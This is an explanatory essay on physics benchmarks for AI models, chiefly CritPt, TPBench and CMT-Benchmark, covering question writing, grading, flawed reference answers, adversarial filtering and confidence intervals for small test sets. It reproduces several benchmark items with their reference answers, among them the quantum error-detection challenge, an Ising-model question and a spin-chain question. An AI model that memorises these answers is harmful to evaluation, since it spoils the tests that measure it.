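*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which suits tests of general abilities but not tests of specialist fields such as virology or topology. In specialist work, equal conditions can still leave people at a disadvantage, because a model's training data includes much of the literature. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, addressed this by paying 24 experts with directly relevant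 experience to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems.

*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. Like Epoch's combined score, this baseline rises with the number of people asked. If two people each have an independent 22% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. The best attempt is a reasonable baseline for testing whether an AI can beat a good specialist, but then the AI should also be scored on its best attempt out of the same number. The average over matched people is the right measure of what a typical specialist can do. A group that discusses its answers and submits one provides a third kind of baseline, and neither the average nor the combined score of people working separately can replace it.

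Readers can choose among these only if the builders report enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, including any bias such as drawing them all from one research group. It also asks for a measure of uncertainty and any differences from the AI test, such as grading people only on questions in their own specialty. Reports on other kinds of benchmark often omit even simpler facts. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of the 49 stated a time limit.

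## 2025: CritPt and TPBench, physics questions drawn from unpublished research

Many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test came from problems their writers had run into in their own experiments, which made the answers hard to look up. In 2025 two groups of physicists also tried to write questions whose answers hadn't been published.

The smaller project, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), appeared in February. It has 57 problems in cosmology and high-energy theory (the theory of elementary particles), ranging from undergraduate to research level. The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Indiana University and an AI institute for astronomy in Chicago, took no problems from public collections, though a new undergraduate exercise can still closely resemble published ones.

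TPBench's answers can take the form of short Python functions. A program runs each function on test inputs and compares the results with the correct ones, so equivalent formulas get the same mark even if they are written differently. Zhu and colleagues cite TPBench and FrontierMath among the influences on CritPt's answer formats. In February 2025 most of TPBench's research-level problems were still unsolved, and Chung and colleagues thought the best models were of limited use to researchers.

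### Where CritPt's questions came from

CritPt, a much larger project, followed in September 2025. More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions worked on it with AI researchers for seven months. The physicists ranged from senior PhD students to professors, and each wrote about their own research. The group was international, but 18 of the paper's 64 authors list the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as an affiliation.

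The contributors wrote 71 challenges, each meant to resemble a small research project, and divided them into 190 shorter checkpoints. (An abstract by Zhu and colleagues for a 2026 physics meeting lists 75 challenges and 200 checkpoints.) The topics range from black holes to cell growth, though 25 challenges involve condensed matter and only two involve biophysics. The contributors compared a challenge to a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student, but this is their judgement of the difficulty rather than a human baseline.

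Most of the challenges are related to papers the contributors had already published, but the answers had to be new. According to Zhu and colleagues, a contributor can write such a question by altering a published result, applying a known method to a system where doing so takes some thought, or asking for an intermediate step that a published calculation left out. Some questions draw on failed attempts and tedious calculations that rarely get into papers.

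Missing steps are easier to check than altered results. A missing step has to lead to the published result, so a mistake in it will often show up in later steps. An altered result can't be compared directly with a published one, but a careful reviewer can undo the alteration and see whether the original comes back.

Only the questions and answers had to be unpublished. A solver had to be able to reach the answer from public knowledge. The Leipzig workshop later set a similar requirement.

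Guessing is a particular problem in physics because many results are 0, 1/2 or π. Some quantities also have the same value in many materials, so a model can get one right by recalling a related case. Contributors therefore usually asked for at least one quantity that depends on the details of the system, such as a number to several decimal places, a large integer or a complicated formula. In the rare cases where a yes-or-no question was essential, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if every answer was right, so random guesses on five questions would have a 1 in 32 chance of earning credit.

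The first tests give some evidence that the answers were also hard to find online, because web search helped OpenAI's GPT-5 only slightly. GPT-5 answered correctly in 37 of 350 runs when it could run code but not search the web, and in 44 when it could also search.

### From the briefing to the final edit

After the introductory conversation with the coordinators, the contributor submitted a draft question and a solution. The solution was often more detailed than a journal paper, with the derivation, any code, data and references, and occasionally a second solution by a different method. Using a second method helps contributors catch their own mistakes, especially when nobody else in the project knows the subject as well.

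During the rounds of revision that followed, physicists and AI researchers read models' attempts together, looking for ambiguous wording, formatting problems and loopholes. They used the models mainly to find faults in the questions, whereas Humanity's Last Exam used them to decide which questions to admit. Zhu and colleagues say they avoided choosing questions based on how a particular model behaved.

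In practice, the difference may be smaller than it sounds. All the contributors had access to leading models, and the coordinators encouraged them to experiment with these. If a contributor closes a loophole that a model has just used, the model will then fail a question it had passed, and a contributor who sees a model solve a draft in a minute may well write a harder one. That could help explain why o3 scored only 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.0%, even though the benchmark had no formal model filter. GPT-5, which came out near the end of the data collection, scored 5.7%, but it was also a stronger model.

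After the revisions, researchers in closely related areas reviewed the whole challenge, and other physicists checked the derivations and algebra. Finally, a science writer edited the text for clarity. All of them, including the writer, had a physics PhD or were working towards one.

This was a far more thorough review than the five minutes that Humanity's Last Exam allowed. But checking a derivation is easier than producing one, and a reviewer can follow correct algebra without noticing that it relies on an assumption the question never stated. GPQA's validators had to answer each question before they learned the writer's answer, and that method is better at exposing such gaps. It would also have taken a lot of work here, because reviewers would have had to solve every challenge again.

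Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, about as much as twenty GPQA questions, and the whole set took over 2,800 hours.

### One challenge and its checkpoints

The one challenge with a public answer is about detecting errors in a quantum computer, whose basic units, called qubits, are easily disturbed. The challenge uses a code that spreads two "logical" qubits over four physical ones. Two checks can detect an error in any one of the four but can't locate it, so the user must discard that run. Each gate that links two qubits fails with probability $p$, producing one of 15 equally likely kinds of error.

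Checkpoint 1 describes a circuit in which two such gates each entangle one pair of qubits. The task is to find the fidelity of the resulting state, which here is the probability that the state is unchanged by errors. Three of the 15 errors leave an entangled pair unchanged, so each pair remains unchanged with probability $1 - 12p/15$. The answer is $(1 - 12p/15)^2$.

Checkpoint 2 keeps the circuit but counts only the runs that pass both checks. Damage to just one pair always shows up. Damage to both goes unnoticed if it is of the same type in each. There are three types, each with probability $4p/15$ per pair, so unnoticed damage has probability $3(4p/15)^2 = 16p^2/75$. Dividing this by the probability of passing the checks gives the share of accepted runs that are bad, and the answer simplifies to

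$$1 - \frac{16p^2}{75 - 120p + 64p^2}$$

If $p$ is 1%, throwing away the detected errors reduces the share of bad states from 1.6% to about 0.002%.

The challenge itself has a longer circuit with five gates, plus a fifth qubit that provides a third check. The task is again to find the fidelity among the accepted runs. With $q = 4p/15$, the reference answer can be written as

$$1 - \frac{9q^2 - 54q^3 + 120q^4 - 96q^5}{1 - 17q + 132q^2 - 512q^3 + 992q^4 - 768q^5}$$

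Nobody is going to guess this formula, but it can be tested quickly at $p = 15/16$. The 15 errors and no error are then all equally likely, so the noise leaves the qubits completely random. All three checks pass one time in eight, and the two logical qubits are in the right state one time in four. The formula matches both values, since $q$ is $1/4$, which gives a denominator of $1/8$ and a fidelity of $1/4$. This doesn't prove the formula, but a single wrong coefficient would have changed the result.

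Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times each on the challenge and the sequence of checkpoints. The table shows how many answers were correct when models had to build on their own earlier answers.

| Model | Challenge | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
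| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Checkpoint 3 repeats the challenge question word for word. The checkpoints are meant to be simpler tasks, but this one is simpler only because the model has already worked through two related problems. If other challenges follow the same pattern, the checkpoint scores partly measure performance on the full problems.

### How the grading works

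A model first solves the problem in ordinary text and formulas. It then copies its final answer into a code template, with instructions to do no further reasoning. This way, the model doesn't have to format its answer while solving the problem, and the grading program still gets an answer it can parse.

The physicist who wrote the question sets the tolerance for a numerical answer, and exact results have to match to 12 significant digits. For a formula, the computer-algebra program SymPy checks whether the model's expression equals the stored one, using special routines the team added for awkward cases. If an answer could take too many forms even for that, the model has to write a Python function that gives the right results on test cases chosen by physicists. When an answer has several parts, they all have to be right.

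The grader can still reject a correct answer written in a form that nobody anticipated. In November 2026, after the CritPt team made the grading more robust, Artificial Analysis, which runs CritPt on new models, regraded all of them on the revised version.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The first scores were very low. In the table below, the challenge scores are averages over five runs on the 70 challenges with private answers. The last two columns give average scores on the checkpoints, which the models answered in order, continuing from either their own earlier answers or the expert's.

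| Model | Challenges | Challenges solved in at least 4 of 5 runs | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, expert's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

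GPT-5's score on the challenges nearly doubled when it could run code, so without tools the test partly measures whether a model can do a long calculation correctly.

The expert's answers couldn't help with the first checkpoint of each challenge, which accounts for 70 of the 187 checkpoints in the test. On the others, they raised the score of GPT-5 without tools by only about 7.5 points. The gain should have been much larger if most of its failures had come from mistakes in earlier steps, so most came from the step it was working on.

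Zhu and colleagues expected CritPt to remain difficult for new models for a substantial time. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% in the first independent run, by Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 30.6% by the time Hugging Face released *physics-intern*, a system that organises a model's work on a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.4% with physics-intern. The system also raised the score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, from 8% to 21.4%, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

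After that, scores rose more slowly. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, reports a score of 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026 and says the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better. The best official score on the original questions is 35.7%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. Official runs don't use an agent harness, the software that lets a model run code and work in many steps.

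In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, although the numbers above, taken alone, suggest that research physics is still well beyond the best models. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, according to the paper's abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. The model could search the literature and write scripts, and it cost less than $3 per problem on average.

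The questions and tools differ, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect a model that solves 49 of 50 new research problems to solve more than a third of a set of graduate warm-up exercises. Either CritPt is much harder than its contributors thought, or the lack of tools lowers models' scores a great deal, or many correct answers get no credit. Ansari and colleagues found many faults in the questions and the grading, which is direct evidence for the last explanation.

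### The cost of private answers

CritPt's authors withhold nearly all the answers, so a tester has to submit a model's answers to the authors' grading server to get a score. Artificial Analysis says approved labs and researchers can get access, case by case.

Keeping the answer key private protects against contamination, but it also means outsiders can't check the key when a model disagrees with it. The quantum circuit challenge is an exception, because anyone can put $15/16$ into its published formula. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its answers and rationales were public, but CritPt's auditors had only the models' answers to compare with their own.

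Outside specialists could check the answers without making them public. Each specialist would solve a challenge and submit a solution before seeing the stored one under a confidentiality agreement. Checking even ten or fifteen randomly chosen challenges this way would show roughly how common errors are. It would also be a better test than the original review, because the specialist couldn't follow the challenge author's derivation.

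Without such access, fixing the questions depends on the authors. In 2026 they and other physicists reviewed all 70 challenges, corrected errors and typos, and added missing information. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original set in its overall index of model ability with a subset of the revised version, CritPt v2. Models now have a code tool but no internet access.

The index uses 40 of the revised challenges and leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Each of those models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full revised set, which is higher than the best official score on the original. The corrections and the code tool may both have contributed to the higher scores.

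Dropping the 30 easiest challenges makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but it also filters the questions by model performance again. The answers to those 30 have the most support, since all 35 attempts by seven models matched the key. Any remaining errors in the key are far more likely to be among the other 40. If three of the 70 reference answers were still wrong and all three were in that harder subset, the error rate would be 4% for the full set and 7.5% for the 40 that remain.

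## 2025: CMT-Benchmark, a panel that rewrote its questions until models failed

CMT-Benchmark appeared in October 2025. Its panel openly kept rewriting each question until four named models all got it wrong, whereas CritPt's coordinators tried not to choose questions according to how a particular model behaved.

The panel consisted of postdocs and professors who work on condensed matter theory, and the paper's 19 authors come from institutions in the United States, Switzerland, Israel and Taiwan. The panel wrote 50 problems. Most concern seven of the field's calculation methods, and the rest test general principles and the ability to set up a sensible model. Pan and colleagues say each problem took an expert hours to write, which is why there are so few.

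The contributors were supposed to write problems that they would expect members of their own research groups, such as a strong graduate student, to answer correctly. Nobody gave the test to graduate students to check this, and changes that made a problem too hard for models may also have made it too hard for students.

### A tool from a graduate class

The panel worked in a shared Google spreadsheet with a custom extension. Two of the authors, James Roggeveen and Michael Brenner of Harvard, had helped develop it for a graduate course in applied mathematics, whose students built a benchmark as coursework. Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the course in *HARDMath2*.

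Every week, each student had to write at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't solve. The problems called for approximate solutions to difficult equations and integrals, so students also had to submit a notebook comparing their formula with a numerical solution. They checked each other's problems as part of the coursework, and in the oral final exam each student had to answer questions about a problem they had submitted. The class produced 211 problems, some adapted from textbooks.

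The students soon found ways to make the model fail. One student disguised a well-known equation for a spreading population by adding a term that merely describes the same process from a moving viewpoint, and models often failed to recognise it. Models also showed a real gap in mathematical skill when they found the general form of a solution but didn't use the starting conditions to work out its constants.

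A third trick, which has less to do with mathematics, is to pad an equation with a term that equals zero for the intended solution. One equation has the solution $u = 1 + \tanh(e^{x-2t})$ with or without a long extra fraction. Models could often solve the short version, but guessed other functions when the fraction was included. This kind of padding can also make a question ambiguous. Any constant except 0 and 2 also satisfies the long equation, so the question has to specify the intended solution.

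### From draft to accepted item

The physicists used the spreadsheet in much the same way:

1. The author entered a question, a reference answer, a written explanation and a list of the symbols that could appear in the answer.
2. The author tested whether the grading program could read the reference answer.
3. Four models attempted the question, and the program marked their answers. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro.
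4. If any of the four was right, the author revised the question and ran the models again.
5. Once all four had failed, another member of the panel reviewed the question and solution.

Everyone could see how the four models did on every problem, which helped the authors write problems that all four failed.

Review was the last step, and the reviewer could read the author's answer and explanation, so only the author had to solve the problem unaided.

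### Grading answers in which the order matters

The answers are numbers, choices from a list, formulas or expressions made of operators. Most of the multiple-choice questions have more than five options, and several can be correct. There is no partial credit.

The program compares two ordinary formulas by giving every symbol a numerical value and checking whether the results agree. This doesn't work for quantum operators, because they stand for actions, such as adding an electron to a site ($c^\dagger$) or removing one ($c$), and the result depends on which action comes first.

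Suppose the reference answer is $c^\dagger c$, which counts the electrons in a given state, and a model answers $1 - cc^\dagger$. The two are equal because electrons obey the rule $cc^\dagger + c^\dagger c = 1$. A program that replaced $c^\dagger$ with 3 and $c$ with 2 would get 6 for the reference and −5 for the model's answer, and would mark the model wrong. It would also accept the wrong answer $cc^\dagger$, which comes to 6 but equals 1 when the state is empty and 0 when it is full.

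The author therefore tells the program, but not the models, which symbols are operators. The program keeps the operators in order and applies the electron rule until every $c^\dagger$ is left of every $c$, an arrangement called normal ordering. This turns $1 - cc^\dagger$ into $c^\dagger c$, which matches the reference. People graded the few problems the program couldn't handle.

### What made the models fail

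Pan and colleagues found that models struggled to turn a verbal description into the right formula or picture. One of their examples concerns electrons on a triangular lattice. Two electrons on the same site repel each other with energy $U_0$, and electrons on neighbouring sites with energy $U_1$. The lattice is at "half filling", the electrons form a regular pattern, and the task is to find the lowest energy per site. In the reference solution, the electrons fill alternate rows, giving an energy per site of $U_1/2$. All three Gemini models proposed a repeating pattern of empty, singly occupied and doubly occupied sites, with an energy per site of $U_0/3 + 2U_1$. Pan and colleagues blame a weak grasp of geometry and the rarity of the striped pattern in textbooks.

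The models may also have assumed a different number of electrons from the reference solution, which has one for every two sites. When a site can hold two electrons, as the energy $U_0$ implies, physicists usually take half filling to mean one electron per site. With that many electrons, $U_0/3 + 2U_1$ is the correct lowest energy when $U_0$ is less than $3U_1$. When $U_0$ is greater than $3U_1$, the electrons spread out evenly and there is no pattern. So unless the full prompt fixed the number of electrons, there is a good case for the Gemini models' answer.

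A second weakness was in handling problems that differ slightly from the textbook case. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small push. Self-propelled particles usually violate it, because they constantly use energy. One question describes a self-propelled particle whose steering is adjusted so that its positions follow the same distribution as in thermal equilibrium, and in this case the theorem holds. All four models gave the usual answer for this type of system without examining the particular equations. The question seems fair, and a good example of what an expert can find by probing a model. It draws on published work by a member of the panel, Federico Ghimenti.

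Models also relied on rules of thumb when a question called for judgement. Quantum Monte Carlo calculates a quantum system's properties by random sampling. It can become impractically slow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which is known as the sign problem. When a question asked what made a particular calculation inefficient, models often blamed the sign problem even though it was absent. Some found the real cause once the question stated that there was no sign problem.

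Finally, models often missed shortcuts. Some problems about interacting particles are equivalent to much simpler ones about particles that don't interact, but a solver has to notice the equivalence.

### One Ising question

Pan and colleagues also give an example from the quantum Ising model, a standard description of a magnet made of many spins. Its energy is

$$H = -\sum_{i,j}\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j + h\sum_i\sigma^x_i + g\sum_i\sigma^z_i$$

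The first term is lowest when neighbouring spins all point up or all point down. The second is a sideways field of strength $h$, which disturbs that order, and the third is a field of strength $g$ along the up–down direction.

If $g$ is zero, up and down are equivalent. When $h$ is small, the spins still settle into one of the two directions, which is called symmetry breaking. Above a critical value of $h$, they no longer do. If $g$ is not zero, the field favours one direction, so there is no symmetry to break and no transition of this kind. CMT-Benchmark reports that some models predicted such a transition anyway.

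The complaint seems to refer to question 31 of the benchmark, or to one very like it. This question asks which of four statements are correct at zero temperature:

- (a) Exciting the system costs no energy when $g=0$ and $h=1$.
- (b) A symmetry-breaking transition occurs at some finite $h$.
- (c) When $g=1$ and $h=10$, the correlation $\langle\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j\rangle$ decays exponentially to zero with distance.
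- (d) When $g=1$ and $h=0.1$, the correlation $\langle\sigma^x_i\sigma^x_j\rangle$ decays to zero as a power of the distance.

The reference answer was (a) and (c). When Ansari and colleagues put the question to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it chose (a) and (b).

Statement (b) doesn't give a value for $g$. An author who has both fields in mind will call it false, but the formula allows $g=0$, where the transition does exist. Statement (c) is false as written. With $g=1$, every spin leans slightly in the direction set by the field, so even distant spins tend to point the same way, and the correlation levels off at a small positive number. Only the "connected" correlation, which subtracts that constant, vanishes. A specialist might assume the subtraction. Statement (a) is true for a one-dimensional chain in which the sum counts each neighbouring pair once, but the question mentions neither condition.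 Given those two conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is right for the question as written.

The audit's reviewer added the missing conditions, restricted (b) to $g=0$, wrote the subtraction into (c), and changed the reference answer to (a), (b) and (c). GPT-5.6 Sol answered the repaired version correctly. The 2025 models may have reached (b) by worse reasoning, but the program graded only the final choice.

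### The first scores

Pan and colleagues gave 17 models one attempt at each question. GPT-5 did best with 15 of 50, or 30%, followed by o3 with 26% and GPT-5-mini with 24%. The average was 11.4%. Eighteen problems went unsolved, and another 8 were each solved by only one model.

The authors concluded that current models could not work as research assistants. They also listed the methods on which models did worst, and noted that every model scored zero on variational Monte Carlo, which uses random sampling to improve a trial description of a quantum state. The percentages in their results imply that only two of the 50 questions were about that method.

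CMT-Benchmark treated the 18 unsolved problems as the clearest sign of what models couldn't do. These problems were also the obvious ones to check for wrong reference answers.

### Did the filter disadvantage its own models?

The four models in the spreadsheet had all failed each question before it went to review. In new runs for the final results, GPT-4o scored 2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 10% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14%, so some of the earlier failures must have been due to chance.

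Repeated rewriting makes such luck more likely. If each of four models has an independent 50% chance of solving a question, and the author's revisions don't make it any harder, all four will fail on one version in 16. An author who tries ten versions then has about a 48% chance of finding one that all four fail. But if this had happened often, the four models would have scored much higher on the second run than they did.

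A filter should lower the scores of the models it uses more than those of other models. The results show little about whether this happened, because the models differ in ability. The four filter models averaged 7.5%. GPT-5, which was not in the spreadsheet, scored 30%, but it was also newer and stronger than the filter models. Five Claude models were not in the spreadsheet either, and they scored between 2% and 10%, with an average of 6.4%, but they may have been worse at these problems.

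HARDMath2 is a better comparison. It used a similar spreadsheet, but its questions only had to make Gemini 2.0 Flash fail. An asterisk marks the models used as a filter.

| Model | HARDMath2 | CMT-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.1% | 4%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 14%* |
| o3 | 52.5% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 46.1% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7% | 12% |
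| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5%* | 10%* |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 2%* |

The two Gemini 2.5 models scored higher than o3 and o4-mini on HARDMath2, which did not use them to filter questions, but lower than both on CMT-Benchmark, which did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also scored slightly higher than o3 on CritPt, which had no formal filter. This pattern would be expected if filtering questions against a model puts that model at a disadvantage.

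This is still fairly weak evidence. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, and the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on CMT-Benchmark is only 6 questions out of 50, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes didn't follow the formatting instructions, so the program couldn't read its answer. Roggeveen and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled "Thinking", and the physicists may have used Gemini 2.5 Flash without that feature.

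On HARDMath2, the filter model scored higher than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were not part of the filter. The large gap was between models that reason at length before they answer, which did much better, and those that don't. The students' questions were evidently hard for non-reasoning models in general.

Any disadvantage didn't extend to the next generation of Gemini. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* listed CMT-Benchmark scores of 39.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 41.0% for GPT-5.2 and 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google ran these tests itself and used a Gemini model to grade the answers. The scores are probably averages over eight attempts. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) labels them pass@8, but a pass@8 score on 50 questions would have to be a multiple of 2%.

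The low Claude scores do show that models other than the four the panel had tried to beat also failed many of the questions. Wrong reference answers may be part of the reason, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

### What rewriting fixes and what it hides

The best argument for rewriting questions against models is that it exposes ambiguity. An author may not notice that a question has a second meaning until a model's answer shows it. Some of the Harvard students at first asked for an "expansion" of a solution without saying how many terms they wanted, and the models' replies made the problem obvious. Pan and colleagues say the process helped their authors too. Models also reply immediately at any hour, which matters when the only colleague who could comment is busy writing their own questions.

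Dozens of attempts to defeat a model also give an expert a fairly good idea of where it goes wrong. Developers can use that information, which a score alone doesn't provide. Roggeveen and colleagues report that their students understood the course material better afterward, partly because they had to solve harder problems than the usual homework.

But the author needs the models to fail, and that weakens the check for ambiguity. If a model misreads a question, the author can add the missing assumption, but then the model may solve it and the author has to write another. Leaving the wording alone gets the question into the benchmark. This can happen even when the author is honest, because a model that rejects statement (c) just looks wrong to someone who always works with connected correlations.

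It can also be hard to tell whether a clarification removes an ambiguity or gives away the answer. The Monte Carlo question became easier once the wording ruled out the sign problem. If a competent researcher could have worked that out from the rest of the question, the author was right to leave it out, because the question was testing whether the solver would notice. If not, the question lacked a necessary assumption. Models fail the same way in both cases, so another specialist has to decide which it is.

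Wrong reference answers are worse, because rewriting doesn't expose them. One sample question in the paper describes a row of $N$ spins in which the links between neighbours alternate between two types, and asks how many states share the lowest energy when the row has open ends. The reference answer is $2^{N/2-1}$, which gives one state for $N=2$. But two spins have just one link, with energy $-\sigma^x_1\sigma^x_2$, so there are two lowest-energy states, one with both spins pointing in the $+x$ direction and one with both in the $-x$ direction. The correct formula is $2^{N/2}$, and a model that gives it will be marked wrong, which helps the question pass the filter.

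A numerical check would have caught this mistake in minutes. The Harvard students had to submit one with each problem, while the physicists only had to provide a written explanation. Many research problems in this field, though not all, have a version small enough to compute.

Reviewers could also have used the models' replies to choose which questions to recheck. When several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the reference, as the Gemini models did on the triangular lattice, someone should solve the question again. The models may still be wrong, as all four were about the self-propelled particle. A reviewer could compare the two answers without knowing which was the author's. On CMT-Benchmark, reviewers instead began with the author's solution to a question that every model had already "failed", which made it easy to assume the models were wrong. Ansari and colleagues'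 auditors had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions.

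## How much fifty questions can show

GPT-5 solved 15 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 problems. Even if all the reference answers had been right, the score would depend on which problems the panel happened to write, and another 50 by the same people might have given 11 or 19. Statisticians can estimate the size of this variation, called sampling error, from the score and the number of questions. The estimate doesn't account for wrong reference answers or for problems that don't represent condensed matter theory as a whole, so a score with little sampling error can still mislead.

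### The interval around 15 out of 50

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Here the true value is the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ questions, Wilson's formula from 1927 gives the interval

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

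where $z$ is 1.96. For 15 out of 50 this is $(0.338 \pm 0.133)/1.077$, or 19% to 44%. GPT-5 may be able to solve a fifth of such problems, or more than two fifths.

AI papers that report error bars mostly use a simpler formula, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on tens of thousands of simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

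For GPT-5, the simple formula gives 17% to 43%, which is close enough. It does much worse near zero. GPT-4o solved one of the 50 problems, for which the simple formula gives an interval from −2% to 6%, while Wilson's gives 0.4% to 10.5%. For a model that solves nothing, the simple interval has zero width, as if the model could never solve such a problem, while Wilson's goes up to 7%. Scores on expert benchmarks usually start near zero, so this flaw affects them immediately. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true score as equally likely.

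An error bar can also measure the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues report an average score of 11.4 ± 2.1% for 17 models. The 2.1 comes from how much the models' scores differ from one another, and doesn't include the uncertainty from giving them all the same small set of questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 50 problems, which gives an interval of 7% to 26% for its solve rate. The overlap with GPT-5's interval doesn't settle whether GPT-5 is really better. Both models attempted the same questions, so comparing their results question by question makes more sense.

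Only questions that one model solved and the other failed help to separate the two. If the models are equally good, each of those questions is equally likely to favor either one. Pan and colleagues give results by topic, not by question, so the number of questions that both models solved is unknown. The table shows some of the possibilities, and its last column gives the chance that equally good models would split at least that unevenly, in either direction.

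| Problems both solved | Only GPT-5 solved | Only Gemini solved | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 6% |
| 0 | 15 | 7 | 13% |

By the usual 5% standard, GPT-5's lead is significant if it solved at least five of the seven problems Gemini solved, and not significant if it solved fewer. Anyone with both models' results for each question could check this quickly, which is a good reason to publish them. A significant lead still wouldn't show that GPT-5 is better at physics, because the panel had rewritten the benchmark's problems until Gemini 2.5 Pro failed them.

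GPT-5's 15-to-13 lead over o3 is much weaker evidence that one model is better. GPT-5 solved a total of four more problems than o3 in the topics where it did better and two fewer in the topics where it did worse, so the models differ on at least six problems. Six tosses of a fair coin split four to two or more unevenly 69% of the time, and a lead of at least two is more likely still if the models differ on more problems.

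Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing whenever two models are tested on the same questions. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removes some of the noise without requiring more data. Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired version of the simple formula also gives overly narrow intervals on small sets. The coin-toss calculation avoids this problem because it is exact.

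### What more attempts can do

Repeated attempts are cheap compared with new questions. Google DeepMind averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce the variance.

Repeated attempts at each question can remove only part of the sampling error, however. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model giving different answers to the same question. If the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across $n$ questions, the first part is $1/(12n)$ and the second, with one attempt per question, is $1/(6n)$. Unlimited attempts would remove only the second part, which is two thirds of the total.

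Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true gap between two models that a test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

$K$ is the number of attempts per question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers vary between attempts. $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models' chances of answering correctly varies from question to question. If both models' chances have the same even spread and a correlation of 0.5, each $\sigma^2$ is $1/6$ and $\omega^2$ is $1/12$. (Miller's worked example uses $1/9$ for $\omega^2$ because of an arithmetic error. Its stated assumptions give $1/6 - 1/12 = 1/12$.) The table shows the resulting gaps in percentage points.

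| Attempts per question | 50 questions | 198 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, a 50-question benchmark can't reliably detect a gap of less than 11 points, however many times each model attempts the questions. When Google DeepMind ran CMT-Benchmark in February 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 1.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. If the scores are averages over eight attempts, as seems likely, the gap would have to be about 14 points to be detected reliably.

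Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a lower temperature, a model that used to get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary between attempts, but its accuracy differs more from question to question. In the even-spread example, the variance between questions triples from $1/12$ to $1/4$, and further attempts can't reduce it.

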